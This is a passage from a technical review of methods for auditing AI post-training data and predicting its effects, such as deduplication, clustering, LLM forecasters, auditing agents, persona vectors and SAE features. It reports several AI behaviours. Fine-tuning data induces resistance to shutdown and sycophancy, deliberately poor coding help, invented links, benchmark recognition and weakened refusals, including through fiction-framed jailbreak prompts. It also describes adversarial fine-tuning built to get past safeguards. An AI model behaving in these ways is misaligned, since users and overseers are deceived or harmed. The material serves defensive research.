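2. Use a hash function to turn each piece into an effectively random number, and keep the smallest number for each text. Repeat with 112 different hash functions.
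3. Divide each text's 112 numbers into 14 bands of eight. Compare two texts only if they match on a whole band.
4. Estimate the similarity from the share of the 112 numbers that match, and group texts that score at least 0.8.
5. Keep one text from each group.

The method works because the smallest number is equally likely to come from any piece in the two texts combined, and the texts have the same minimum only if they share that piece. The chance of a match is therefore equal to their Jaccard similarity, s. The bands avoid the need to compare every pair of texts, but can miss some duplicates. The chance that step 3 picks out a pair is

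1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴,

or 92 per cent when s is 0.8 and 5 per cent when it is 0.5. With only eight bands, as in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project that collected old Polish texts, the chance at 0.8 is 77 per cent.

Deduplication that compares whole documents will also miss a passage copied into a much longer document, because the overall similarity is low. After deduplication, the Polish project checked 2,944 documents and found that in about 6 per cent of them, at least half of the text also appeared elsewhere in the collection.

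Paraphrases are even harder to detect because MinHash compares characters or words, not meanings. *DecomposeRL* (2026) therefore adds a second pass that removes claims with similar embeddings. Neither pass is likely to catch a recurring phrase in otherwise different responses. Sharing the phrase "I hope it is correct" raises the Jaccard similarity of two 1,000-character responses by less than 0.01. Counting the rows that contain each short phrase is a better way to find such repetition.

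### What clusters show and miss

Clustering groups rows with similar embeddings, so an auditor can read a few rows from each group instead of a random sample. This makes small, distinctive groups more likely to be noticed, but only if there are enough clusters. If Tülu 3's 940,000 rows formed 100 clusters, the average cluster would have 9,400 rows, and an auditor reading a few from each could easily miss the 220 prompts about the model's maker. Bringing the average down to 220 rows would take about 4,300 clusters.

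Clusters also tend to follow topic more than style. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped them by subject, such as money, time or counting objects. Instruction-following embeddings did much the same, even when instructed to group the solutions by reasoning style. The team got groups based on style, such as solutions that used "first" and "then", only by clustering on SAE features related to reasoning.

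Ordinary embeddings mix style and content, as *Focus On Facts* (2026) points out. Embeddings made for style may not fix this, because *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) found that one such set still contained a lot of information about content. To find habits of style, an auditor may do better to cluster written descriptions of the rows, as TURF does.

Clusters contain only rows that exist, so they can't directly reveal a gap, but a table of counts sometimes can. Suppose that in a set of 100,000 rows, 12 per cent of the prompts are in lower case and 30 per cent of the responses are long. If the two features were unrelated, about 3,600 rows would have both. Finding none would be strong evidence of a gap, but the auditor would notice this only if they had listed both features.

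If a feature is missing from every row, as software tools were from most of Claude's safety data, the auditor needs to compare the dataset with something outside it. For example, the auditor can cluster the training prompts together with a sample of real users' prompts and look for clusters that contain almost only users' prompts. This wouldn't help with uses that people haven't yet discovered.

### From dataset features to a model's behaviour

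Text-only audits describe a dataset, but developers also want to know which of its features will change a model. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2026) looked for dataset features that make a model easier to jailbreak after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and attacked each copy with three automated methods. The table shows the attacks' average success rates.

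| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 18.8 |
| General instructions | 52,002 | 20.4 |
| Electrical engineering | 1,131 | 20.0 |
| Law | 500 | 21.7 |
| Cybersecurity | 476 | 21.7 |
| Harmful requests, first set | 4,948 | 42.5 |
| Harmful requests, second set | 4,994 | 61.7 |

Training on harmful answers clearly weakened the model's safeguards. The evidence that the other four datasets did so is much weaker. For each attack, success rates move in steps of 1.25 points, as they would with 80 test prompts. The largest increase from any of these four was 5 points on one attack, or about four prompts.

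Pandey and colleagues then measured 13 features of each dataset, including length, toxicity, sentiment and variety of vocabulary, and correlated them with the success rates. Attack success had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the length of responses and −0.71 with the variety of their vocabulary. They report a p-value below 0.001 for both, which would be right for 18 independent data points. They may have counted each of the six datasets three times, once for each attack. But three attacks on the same model don't provide three independent data points, and with only six the p-value is about 0.11.

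Six datasets are too few to test 13 features. After a Bonferroni correction, a feature would need a p-value below 0.0038. Even a feature whose values put all six datasets in the same order as their success rates would barely pass, with a p-value of 0.0028. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.7 would take about 22 datasets.

More datasets wouldn't show which features cause the vulnerability, because the two harmful sets differ from the others in many ways at once. Their responses average 123 and 374 tokens, compared with 45 to 65 in the general, engineering and legal sets, so length may predict vulnerability only because the harmful answers happened to be long. Pandey and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a feature's effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case changes in the model's activations. They attribute 93 per cent of the effect of toxic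 prompts to those changes. But the method assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the feature and the outcome, which is hard to justify with six datasets that differ so much.

The correlations are still useful as a list of things to test. To find out whether long responses weaken safeguards, a team could shorten the responses in one harmless dataset without changing their advice, then train several models on each version.

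## Using language models to read a dataset and predict its effects

A correlation audit might show that the word "elucidate" tends to appear with code, but someone still has to think of the features to count and decide which results matter. A language model can do some of this work. Developers use language models to label each row of a dataset, describe how one dataset differs from another, and predict what training on a dataset will do.

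Labelling rows one at a time has the same limits as any per-example filter, and totalling the labels measures only what the rubric covers. If the rubric covers helpfulness, harmlessness and accuracy, the totals for the 208 outdated bird names might show slightly low accuracy, but not that the speaker seems to live in the nineteenth century. A model that describes a dataset or predicts its effects can detect this because it processes many rows together and gives an answer about all of them.

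### Describing how two datasets differ

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, set out an approach that later systems have built on:

1. Show a language model a few texts from each set and have it complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1…". Repeat with other texts to collect 60 candidate descriptions.
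2. Draw 400 random pairs, with one text from each set. For each candidate, have a second model judge which text in each pair fits the description better.
3. Rank the candidates by how often the text from the right set fits better.

The score in the last step estimates

CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)],

where h(x₁, x₀) is 1 if the text from group 1 fits the description better and 0 if it doesn't. A useless description scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

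The first step used only five texts from each set because GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at most. Five texts are too few to reveal a small difference. But if a phrase occurs in 5 per cent of one set and 1 per cent of the other, the 400 pairs would contain it about 20 times on one side and 4 on the other, which is good evidence of a difference. The system can therefore confirm a small difference much more easily than it can propose one. To make small differences easier to propose, the team trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart and put the rows it classified with the most confidence in some of the prompts.

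On 54 classification datasets, the best version produced a description close to a human one 76 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a smaller GPT-3 without fine-tuning or the checking step. The system also found flaws in well-known datasets. For example, its output showed that a dataset many researchers used to test for subjective writing contrasted film reviews with plot summaries.

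Two datasets usually differ in many ways, and the most obvious difference may be irrelevant. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore had users state what they wanted to know. In one test, two sets differed partly in topic but completely in language, and the user asked only about topic. Across 300 such problems, stating the goal made the system correct 12 per cent more often. The team also kept half of each set aside, so that evaluators could check a description on rows the system hadn't used to write it. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) extends the idea to clusters and trends over time, using phrases such as "asks about COVID symptoms" as the parameters of a statistical model.

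The comparison set largely determines what an auditor will find. Tülu 3's main coding chunk would stand out from the rest of the data for being about programming, but its formal wording would be easier to notice next to another coding chunk. Comparing two sets can't reveal a habit they share, as would happen if the same model wrote both and ended 90 per cent of its answers in each with a question.

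Holding the prompts fixed is one way to remove differences in topic. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) collects two models' responses to the same 1,000 prompts, has a language model list the differences in each pair, then clusters and summarises them. It keeps a cluster only if at least 65 per cent of its differences point to the same model. An auditor could adapt this method by having a trusted model answer the prompts in a chunk of the dataset and comparing its answers with the chunk's responses.

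### How much a model can take in at once

Current models can read far more than 2,048 tokens, so an auditor could give one a thousand rows and ask what is odd about them. Jiang and colleagues tried this with 990 ordinary texts and ten that contained planted correlations, such as Croatian text with many emojis. The language model found the correlations only some of the time, and shuffling the texts could change the result even with the randomness in the model's output turned off. Their SAE method found the planted correlations. It also found larger differences between datasets than language models did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. They mostly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive model, so a stronger language model might have done better.

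Part of the difficulty is counting. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on long lists of short texts that are easy to classify, with questions such as which label was most common. Most models scored below 50 per cent when the list was 128,000 tokens long. They could label the texts, but had trouble finding the relevant ones and combining the results. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On lists longer than about 64,000 tokens, GPT-5 nano did no better at high reasoning effort than at low, and DeepSeek-R1 often ran out of space before it gave an answer.

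Newer models may count better, but a program can count exactly and with little compute. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that models reasoned better from a ready-made tally than from the full records, even when all the records fitted in the context. It makes sense for a model to read a sample and suggest patterns, for a program to tally them over every row, and for the model to interpret the totals.

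### A test with 6,575 datasets

Predicting a dataset's effects is harder than describing it, because the effects may have nothing to do with its subject. Ye and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, released 6,575 datasets with known side effects on which to test such predictions. Each contains about 150 prompts and responses and targets one of eight behaviours:

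- encouraging self-harm
- encouraging drunk driving
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- speaking as if from the nineteenth century
- becoming distressed or hostile when criticised
- favouring academic careers
- siding with a more advanced civilisation against humanity

The team measured three properties of each dataset. For elicitation, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the dataset and tested it with 75 to 96 prompts, most of which didn't mention the behaviour. The behaviour had to score above the upper end of the original model's 95 per cent confidence interval and appear in at least three responses. For naturalness, an LLM judge repeatedly compared two datasets and chose the one that looked more like real post-training data. For surprise, three versions of GPT-5.6 each read the whole dataset and picked which of the eight listed behaviours they expected it to induce.

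Datasets needed only the first property to be included, so some in the collection look artificial and some have predictable effects. Many look as natural as real data from Tülu 3. One of these contains answers to questions about thickening a stew, fixing a printer and the architects of Hagia Sophia. After the model was trained on this dataset, 5 of its 80 test responses showed some sign of encouraging self-harm.

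All three model auditors missed the target behaviour in 20 per cent of the datasets. If they had guessed independently, they would all have missed it in 67 per cent (0.875³), so reading the data clearly helped. Unlike a real auditor, they also knew from the instructions that every dataset induced one of the eight behaviours, and they couldn't answer "none". When Claude Opus 4.8 had to suggest up to four effects without a list, one of its suggestions fully matched the target in only 19 per cent of datasets. In another 19 per cent, none matched even weakly.

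Most of the effects appeared in more than one model. The team trained five other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on every dataset, and 72 per cent of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five. The figure was 84 per cent for datasets whose effects the auditors had predicted and 53 per cent for those that all three had missed. An auditor can therefore often learn something about a dataset's effects without knowing which model will be trained on it, though less often when the effect is surprising.

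### An answer that is usually right

To compare language models with people, Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers and analysed the answers of the 21 who passed an attention check. These 21 made 168 predictions about 64 of the datasets. They saw ten rows at first and could open the rest, which they did about a third of the time.

The team had planned to count only the target behaviour as correct. After the study, they found that each of the 64 datasets also induced at least one other behaviour on the list, so they gave credit for any behaviour a dataset induced. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions under both rules. The last row shows what someone would score by giving the same answer every time, and is not from the study.

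| Predictor | Any induced behaviour | Target behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50 | 12.5 |
| Researchers | 63 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort | 86 | 57 |
| Always answering "resisting shutdown" | at least 67 | 12.5 |

Under the more generous rule, someone who always answered "resisting shutdown" would have beaten the researchers without reading any of the data, because 43 of the 64 datasets induced that behaviour. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning on these datasets makes the small model more willing to engage with questions about being shut down, which the original model often met with a disclaimer or a stock refusal. If so, resistance to shutdown is a common result of this kind of training and is weak evidence of what a particular dataset contains.

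Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 192 predictions, 110 named the target. Another 64 gave "resisting shutdown" instead, and 44 of those earned credit, as did 12 of the remaining 18. Without credit for those 44, the model would have scored 64 per cent instead of 86.

The stricter rule is therefore a better measure of how well a predictor reads the data. The model's 57 per cent is still far above both chance and the researchers' 21 per cent. The researchers probably did slightly better than chance, but they made so few predictions that their true margin could be close to zero. Larger models were not always better. Across the whole collection, the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 versions was the most accurate on only some types of dataset.

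A single answer from a model is also noisy, and averaging repeated answers is an easy way to reduce the noise. When the team asked GPT-5.6 Luna the same question eight times with the options in a different order, the reliability of one answer was 0.67, compared with 0.94 for the average of eight.

Auditors may fail to predict some effects because those effects don't appear in every training run. For a follow-up collection with 18 behaviours, Ye and colleagues made the entry test stricter, partly because a model trained on random rows from Tülu 3 could pass the original test for some behaviours. That also makes the 72 per cent transfer rate harder to interpret, since some of those effects might have appeared after almost any fine-tuning. When they retrained the small model on 540 of the new datasets, only 66 per cent passed the stricter test for their target behaviour again, and those that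 failed tended to have had weak effects the first time.

The datasets are also much smaller than real ones, entirely synthetic, and limited to single exchanges. Nobody has shown what happens to these effects when the 150 rows are part of a 900,000-row mix. The results are better evidence that ordinary-looking data can have surprising effects than of how often this happens.

### Forecasters trained on past results

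A developer usually needs to know whether a dataset will cause a problem at all. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) posed that question more than 5,000 times, for combinations of 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes such as deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. They measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, before and after fine-tuning on 1,000 rows. They counted an increase in misaligned answers only if it was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after training on harmless questions and answers.

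The test used 426 of these combinations, pairing the five most capable models with nine datasets. The forecasters that learned from past results were trained only on results from other models and other datasets. The failure mode increased in 22 per cent of cases. The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case with an increase above a random case without one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

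| Forecaster | Reads the dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The model to be trained, predicting its own behaviour | Yes | 0.45 |
| Frontier models with a prompt | Yes | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | Yes | 0.68 |
| How often each failure mode increased in the past | No | 0.71 |
| Frontier models, also shown results from weaker models trained on the same data | Yes | 0.72–0.76 |
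| A trained combination of four signals | Yes | 0.80 |

Trained forecasters did better than prompted ones, but so did a simple base rate. Using only how often each failure mode had increased in other training runs worked better than having a frontier model read 100 rows. As with the shutdown result, a predictor can score well by knowing which side effects are common.

A base rate can't help a developer choose between datasets because it is the same for all of them. On questions about a single failure mode, it scored exactly 0.5. A forecaster that also used the model's behaviour before training scored 0.70 on these questions, and adding information from the dataset raised its score to about 0.80.

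The best forecaster gets that information in two stages. An agent samples and searches the dataset, typically reading 100 to 200 rows, and writes a report of at most 200 words on any corrupting patterns. Another model then scores how coherently the data pushes towards each of the 16 failure modes. The forecast p comes from a logistic regression:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b.

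Here α is the failure mode's base rate, γ is the dataset's score for that failure mode, B is the dataset's highest score for any failure mode, and b is how often the model chose the misaligned answer before training. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average. The forecast is 12 per cent if all four are average, and 48 per cent if B and γ are instead both one standard deviation above average.

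B and γ are almost perfectly correlated, and removing γ leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the negative weight on γ doesn't mean that pushing towards a failure makes it less likely. The important factor is how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour of any kind. The forecaster therefore mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, then uses base rates to predict which problems will appear.

Training also helped the forecaster give realistic probabilities. When Chen and colleagues put the same four signals in a prompt for GPT-5.6 Sol, its AUROC was almost as high, at 0.79. But its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the trained forecaster. Answering "22 per cent" every time would have scored 0.173.

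These results are weaker evidence about aggregate flaws than the AUROC suggests. In ten of the 32 datasets, every row contains a fault, such as flattery or an invented statistic. The fault is mild enough to pass a safety check, but a careful reader could identify it from that row alone. The forecaster predicts how far the damage will spread. The test set also has only nine datasets, six of them versions of the same collection of conversations. When the team repeated the analysis with other random splits of the data, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

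Two frontier models forecast best when given 100 rows, and slightly worse with 200 or 350. The make-up of the datasets also explains why 100 rows were enough, since half or all of the rows had the same fault. If a pattern occurs in only 1 per cent of rows, a random sample of 100 will miss it completely 37 per cent of the time.

A forecast can make row-by-row labelling more useful. In a mixture of harmless and faulty rows, a classifier flagged 2 per cent of the rows in which the assistant deliberately gave poor help with code. Adding the forecaster's findings about the whole dataset to the classifier's prompt raised this to 21 per cent. The benefit of deleting the flagged rows is less clear. In ordinary conversations, removing 244 of 1,000 rows reduced misaligned answers by about 1 percentage point in one model and by less than 0.3 in three others. For GPT-4.1, deleting 244 rows at random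 worked better.

### Agents that also question the trained model

An auditor who can train the model can test it instead of relying on a forecast. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent that inspects a fine-tuning dataset and questions the model before and after training. The agent can use what it finds in the data to decide what to ask. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

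The team tested the agent on eight models fine-tuned to get round their safeguards and five fine-tuned for ordinary purposes. In the harmful cases, each row of data looked harmless enough to pass content moderation. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2 per cent of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With access only to individual rows of the dataset, it detected 23.1 per cent. With access only to the two models, it detected 1.4 per cent, since questioning a model is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know what to ask.

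An agent that read rows one at a time often missed harmful data that made up only 1 per cent of a dataset. It found the data when other models first summarised every part of the dataset and combined the summaries. Number sequences from a misaligned teacher model were the hardest case, as expected if the text contains nothing for a reader to understand.

A single audit with access to the data and both models caught 5.6 per cent of the harmful cases at a threshold that allowed no false alarms. This rose to 49.4 per cent when another agent reviewed ten such audits and made the final decision. The exact rates are uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of ordinary models, so one false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by a full percentage point.

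Even a false alarm rate that low would be a burden if harmful jobs were rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful. The agent would catch about 56 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. Some of the false alarms might still deserve attention. One model in the ordinary group, trained on Kashmiri text, had become slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests, although nobody had intended that.

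## Using the model's internal representations to predict what it will learn

A person or language model reading a dataset has to guess what another model will learn from it. Before training, researchers can instead pass the dataset through the model they plan to train and use its activations to predict which internal features the data would strengthen or weaken. This requires access to the activations, so outside auditors can't use the method on closed models such as GPT-4.1.

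### Why a model's own features might predict its training

A model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own activations. Many features correspond to a direction in those activations. To measure how strongly a text activates such a feature, researchers take the dot product v · a, where v is the feature's direction and a is the activations.

The case for these measurements is that fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has. *Predictive Data Debugging*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that having a language model read a dataset gives only a guess about what another model will learn, whereas researchers can measure this directly using the second model's features.

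In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems and used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare the model's features before and after. The 100 features that changed most accounted for 25 per cent of the total change. Switching off the most-changed features quickly destroyed the model's ability at mathematics, while switching off random ones did not.

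To predict which features would change in training, the team put worked solutions from the dataset in the original model's prompt and recorded how much each feature changed. Of the 100 features that changed most in this test, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most in training. If the SAE had 10,000 features, two random lists of 100 would share one on average. The team then measured how closely the predicted features were related to each subject in a general knowledge test. In three models, this score correlated above 0.7 with the actual changes in performance.

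Mathematical ability is an obvious thing to learn from mathematics problems. Also, examples in a prompt are not always a good substitute for training. In the privacy experiments of Goel and colleagues, training on examples of proactive help did great damage, but putting examples in a prompt had no significant effect.

A more basic objection is that the features may be mislabelled. A language model usually writes an SAE feature's description from a small sample of text. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used ten phrases that activated the feature and ten that did not. A feature labelled "bold text" might respond only to bold text in one file format.

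Features may also change during training. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tracks changes with an SAE trained on the original model, because any difference in a fixed SAE's output must come from the model. However, a feature's old description may no longer fit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which favours designing models to be interpretable from the start, argues more generally that ordinary training rewards prediction but does nothing to tie it to features people can read.

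### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to measure character traits inside a model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure can extract a vector automatically from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy. To screen training data with one:

1. Collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result is the persona vector, v.
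2. Take a training row with prompt x and response y, and have the untrained model write its own response, y′, to the same prompt.
3. Calculate the projection difference,

   v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

   where a(x, y) is the model's activations for that prompt and response.
4. Average the differences over the dataset. A positive average suggests that training will push the model towards the trait.

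The comparison in step 3 matters because a model has little to learn from responses like its own. Suppose a dataset's responses average 4.0 on a flattery vector. If the model's own responses to the same prompts average 3.9, training should hardly change how much it flatters people. If the model's responses average 2.0, the dataset is much more of a concern.

Like the log-linear score for owls, the average can reveal a shift too small to see in any single row. But something other than the trait could cause the shift, such as a difference in length that affects the average, so a trusted dataset of the same kind is again a useful baseline.

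*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training, which is some evidence that the vectors last. But the auditor has to know which trait to look for, and some traits are hard to measure. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure could not extract vectors for certain traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked instead.

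### Simulating training with an average

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, use the training data itself to make the vector. They call the task of predicting unintended behaviour before training Data2Behavior. Their method has four steps:

1. Pass each of the n training rows through the untrained model and record the activations hᵢ at its last token, in every layer.
2. Average them for each layer: h = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ.
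3. While the same model answers a test question, add a multiple of this average to its activations: ã = a + αh.
4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour.

The number α sets the strength of the simulation. The method doesn't need examples with and without the trait, but someone still has to write test questions that would reveal the trait.

The team tested the method on text meant to create a preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. People and language models had screened the text to remove anything visibly related to the preference. The table shows how often, as a percentage, Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

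| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |

The method predicted the direction of change in three of the four cases and came close to the size of the change in two. It badly underestimated the effect for Reagan, and it predicted that the preference for New York would rise, when in fact it almost disappeared. Training on ordinary data also reduced the New York figure, to 0.8 per cent, so fine-tuning itself seems to have removed the preference.

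The team also tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12b-it. It predicted that pandas would be Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's favourite 23.2 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 63.4 per cent. It also predicted that harmless instruction data would raise Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe responses from 40.75 to 52.1 per cent, but the rate rose only to 44.85 per cent.

These predictions are probably better than an auditor could expect in practice. Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but an auditor would not know in advance which value would produce it. The choice of α matters because predictions for Reagan typically rose slightly between α = 1 and α = 2, then fell at α = 3 as the model began to produce repetitive nonsense.

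The method's main advantage is speed. The team estimates that it takes about 20 per cent of the computing time needed for fine-tuning. For pandas, it took 449 seconds instead of 2,519 on Qwen3-14B, and 708 instead of 7,371 on Gemma. Four rows were enough to predict some increase in the preference for Reagan, but every row in that dataset came from the biased source. If only 1 per cent had, the average would have contained about a hundredth of the signal. The team hasn't tested such mixtures.

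An average may also miss signals in some kinds of data. Wang and colleagues found that text from the New York dataset made the phrase "New York City" more probable inside the model than ordinary text did, and that the difference grew as the model read further. But Hadley and Gultepe found no trace of the teacher's favourite animal in the average activations for number sequences.

### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

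Preference data comes with its own comparison, because each pair has a chosen and a rejected response. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used this to audit Dolci, the public post-training data for Olmo 3, which has about 260,000 preference pairs. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's SFT data and trained an SAE on activations from one of its layers. The audit then worked as follows:

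1. Group SAE features that tend to be active together, such as several features related to refusing.
2. Group preference pairs whose two responses, taken together, activate similar features. Ignore which response won.
3. For each pair i and feature group m, calculate

   uᵢₘ = (1/|Rₘ|) Σ (Cᵢ − Jᵢ),

   where Rₘ is the set of features in the group and the sum runs over them. C is 1 if the feature is active in the chosen response and 0 if not, and J is the same for the rejected response.
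4. Subtract the average score outside a group of pairs from the average inside it.
5. Repeat the calculation on two separate halves of the data, and keep only results with the same sign in both.

Suppose a group of pairs contains requests for crime stories, and a refusal feature is active in 10 per cent of the chosen responses and 40 per cent of the rejected ones. The feature's average score in this group is −0.30. If its average in the other pairs is +0.02, the difference is −0.32, which suggests that DPO will make the model less likely to refuse requests for crime stories. Step 4 is needed because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset and so activate more features. Step 2 ignores which response was chosen because the result would otherwise be circular.

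A second version of the audit groups pairs by features of the prompt instead. This can reveal properties that are more common in chosen responses only when the user asks about a particular subject.

To check the predictions, the team trained the model with DPO and compared the features of its responses before and after. The first version's predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in how much different feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). The second version's R² was 0.58. Its groups often made up only around 0.1 per cent of the data, or 260 pairs, so their effect on the model was harder to detect.

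An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test used Dolci's own prompts and the same SAE features that produced the predictions. The result shows that DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between chosen and rejected responses. It is weaker evidence about prompts unlike those in the dataset, where the most surprising side effects appear. It also doesn't show whether internal features are better than reading the data. Chen and colleagues' forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.80 without using the target model's activations, but on a different task.

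### What the audit found in Dolci

The most serious finding was that Dolci's preference data weakens refusals. Some prompts present a harmful request as fiction, and the chosen response complies while the rejected one refuses. One prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find someone who can supply a particular substance. Before DPO, the model refused to help with a supposed thriller about an illegally modified gun, but afterward it tried to help.

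Models of several sizes complied with more harmful requests after DPO. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so part of the change was a general decline in refusals, which users might welcome.

Other problems appeared only on narrow subjects. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model supplied many more links, almost all of them invented. A rater who doesn't click the links could easily mistake them for useful references.

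The model also began to praise users who sent it profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Before DPO, it had responded neutrally. Its scores on general tests of sycophancy hardly changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

One group of preference pairs asked for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The chosen responses were vivid descriptions of the scene, and the rejected ones were polite refusals. After DPO, the model readily wrote such stories. A developer would probably not think to test for this in advance. The audit also found data that taught the model to recognise which benchmark a question came from, which could make its later test scores less reliable.

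### A planted trait and incomplete repairs

Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether they could stop a model from learning something in its data. They tried four kinds of intervention:

- removing the examples or individual tokens that express the unwanted concept
- adding a prompt during training that asks for the concept, so that the model doesn't learn to produce it unprompted
- adding a steering vector for the concept during training, for the same reason
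- subtracting a penalty from the reward, r′ = r − λs, where s measures how strongly the response expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the penalty

All four assume that the reward is a sum of separate parts, one for each concept, so that cancelling one leaves the others alone.

In a controlled test, the team planted traits in the data, including a fondness for goblins like the one that had spread through ChatGPT. They rewrote 5 per cent of the SFT responses to include the trait and added it to the chosen responses for 5 per cent of the DPO prompts. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half its answers on standard benchmarks. The interventions greatly reduced these mentions, although removing tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness.

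Goodfire presents the goblin test as proof that its method can both find and fix a known problem. The paper mostly describes the fix, for which the team made a goblin vector from separate examples of the trait. The test is therefore better evidence that developers can remove a known trait than that they can discover an unknown one. The problems in Dolci are stronger evidence of discovery because nobody had planted them.

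Repairing those problems was harder. Across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, only penalising the reward fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests without adding many refusals of harmless ones. The best intervention for the invented links reduced them by a statistically significant amount, but not to their level before DPO. The best interventions for physics flattery, questionable fan fiction and benchmark recognition produced average reductions that were not statistically significant.

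The fan fiction persisted after the team removed matching examples from the preference data. They then found many more similar examples in the SFT data, so auditing only the preference data would have missed most of the material.

The assumption that concepts are separate often fails, as it did for formatting. Interventions aimed at one habit, such as bold type, also reduced others, such as emojis and tables. Interventions using SAE features were more selective but removed less of the target habit.

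The experiments also showed a feature clearly changing during training. When the team used steering to strengthen refusals, the refusal vector they had calculated before training had less effect on the trained model. A newly calculated vector was also weaker than expected, but by a smaller margin.

Goodfire, the authors' company, is building these techniques into Silico, a platform it markets to developers who train models, so it has a commercial interest in the results. It has released a tool for browsing the groups it found in Dolci, which lets outsiders check whether the examples in each group match the group's description.

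### SAE features as a general way to compare datasets

An SAE can also describe text without predicting what a particular model will learn. Jiang and colleagues pass any text through one "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record the highest activation of each SAE feature. To compare two datasets, they calculate the difference in the share of texts that activate each feature.

They tested the method on film descriptions from different genres and on answers written in different tones. A language model compared the top five features with the true difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related description and 0 for anything else. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones.

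The method also found differences that nobody had planted. Grok 4 was 20 percentage points more likely than nine other leading models to clarify an ambiguous question. LLaVA-Next, a model fine-tuned to handle images, sometimes inserted a stray "everybody" or "nobody" into its answers, unlike the model it was based on. Comparing a new chunk of data with trusted data in a similar way could reveal a verbal habit before training.

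SAE features can be particularly useful for finding texts by how they behave rather than by their topic. When the team searched for examples of a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned one that repeated the same French phrase.

The feature labels need checking, however. The team had to relabel the top 200 features before comparing models, and search worked best on text like the SAE's own training data. About 4,000 of the SAE's 65,536 features had no description, possibly because Goodfire, which made the SAE, had removed many harmful ones. That would be a serious gap for an auditor looking for harmful content. Using a separate reader model also weakens the argument for using internal features, because the target model may represent the data differently.

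### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Data attribution works in the other direction, starting from a behaviour and estimating which training examples caused it. Influence functions do this by asking how the behaviour would change if one row counted slightly more in training. For a row z and a measure of behaviour φ, the estimate is

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L(z) is the model's loss on the row, and ∇L(z) is the rate at which that loss changes with each parameter. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, hence the minus sign. The Hessian, H, measures how the slope of the total loss changes as the parameters move, and multiplying by H⁻¹ gives an estimate of where the parameters would settle. Multiplying by ∇φ converts the change in parameters into a change in behaviour.

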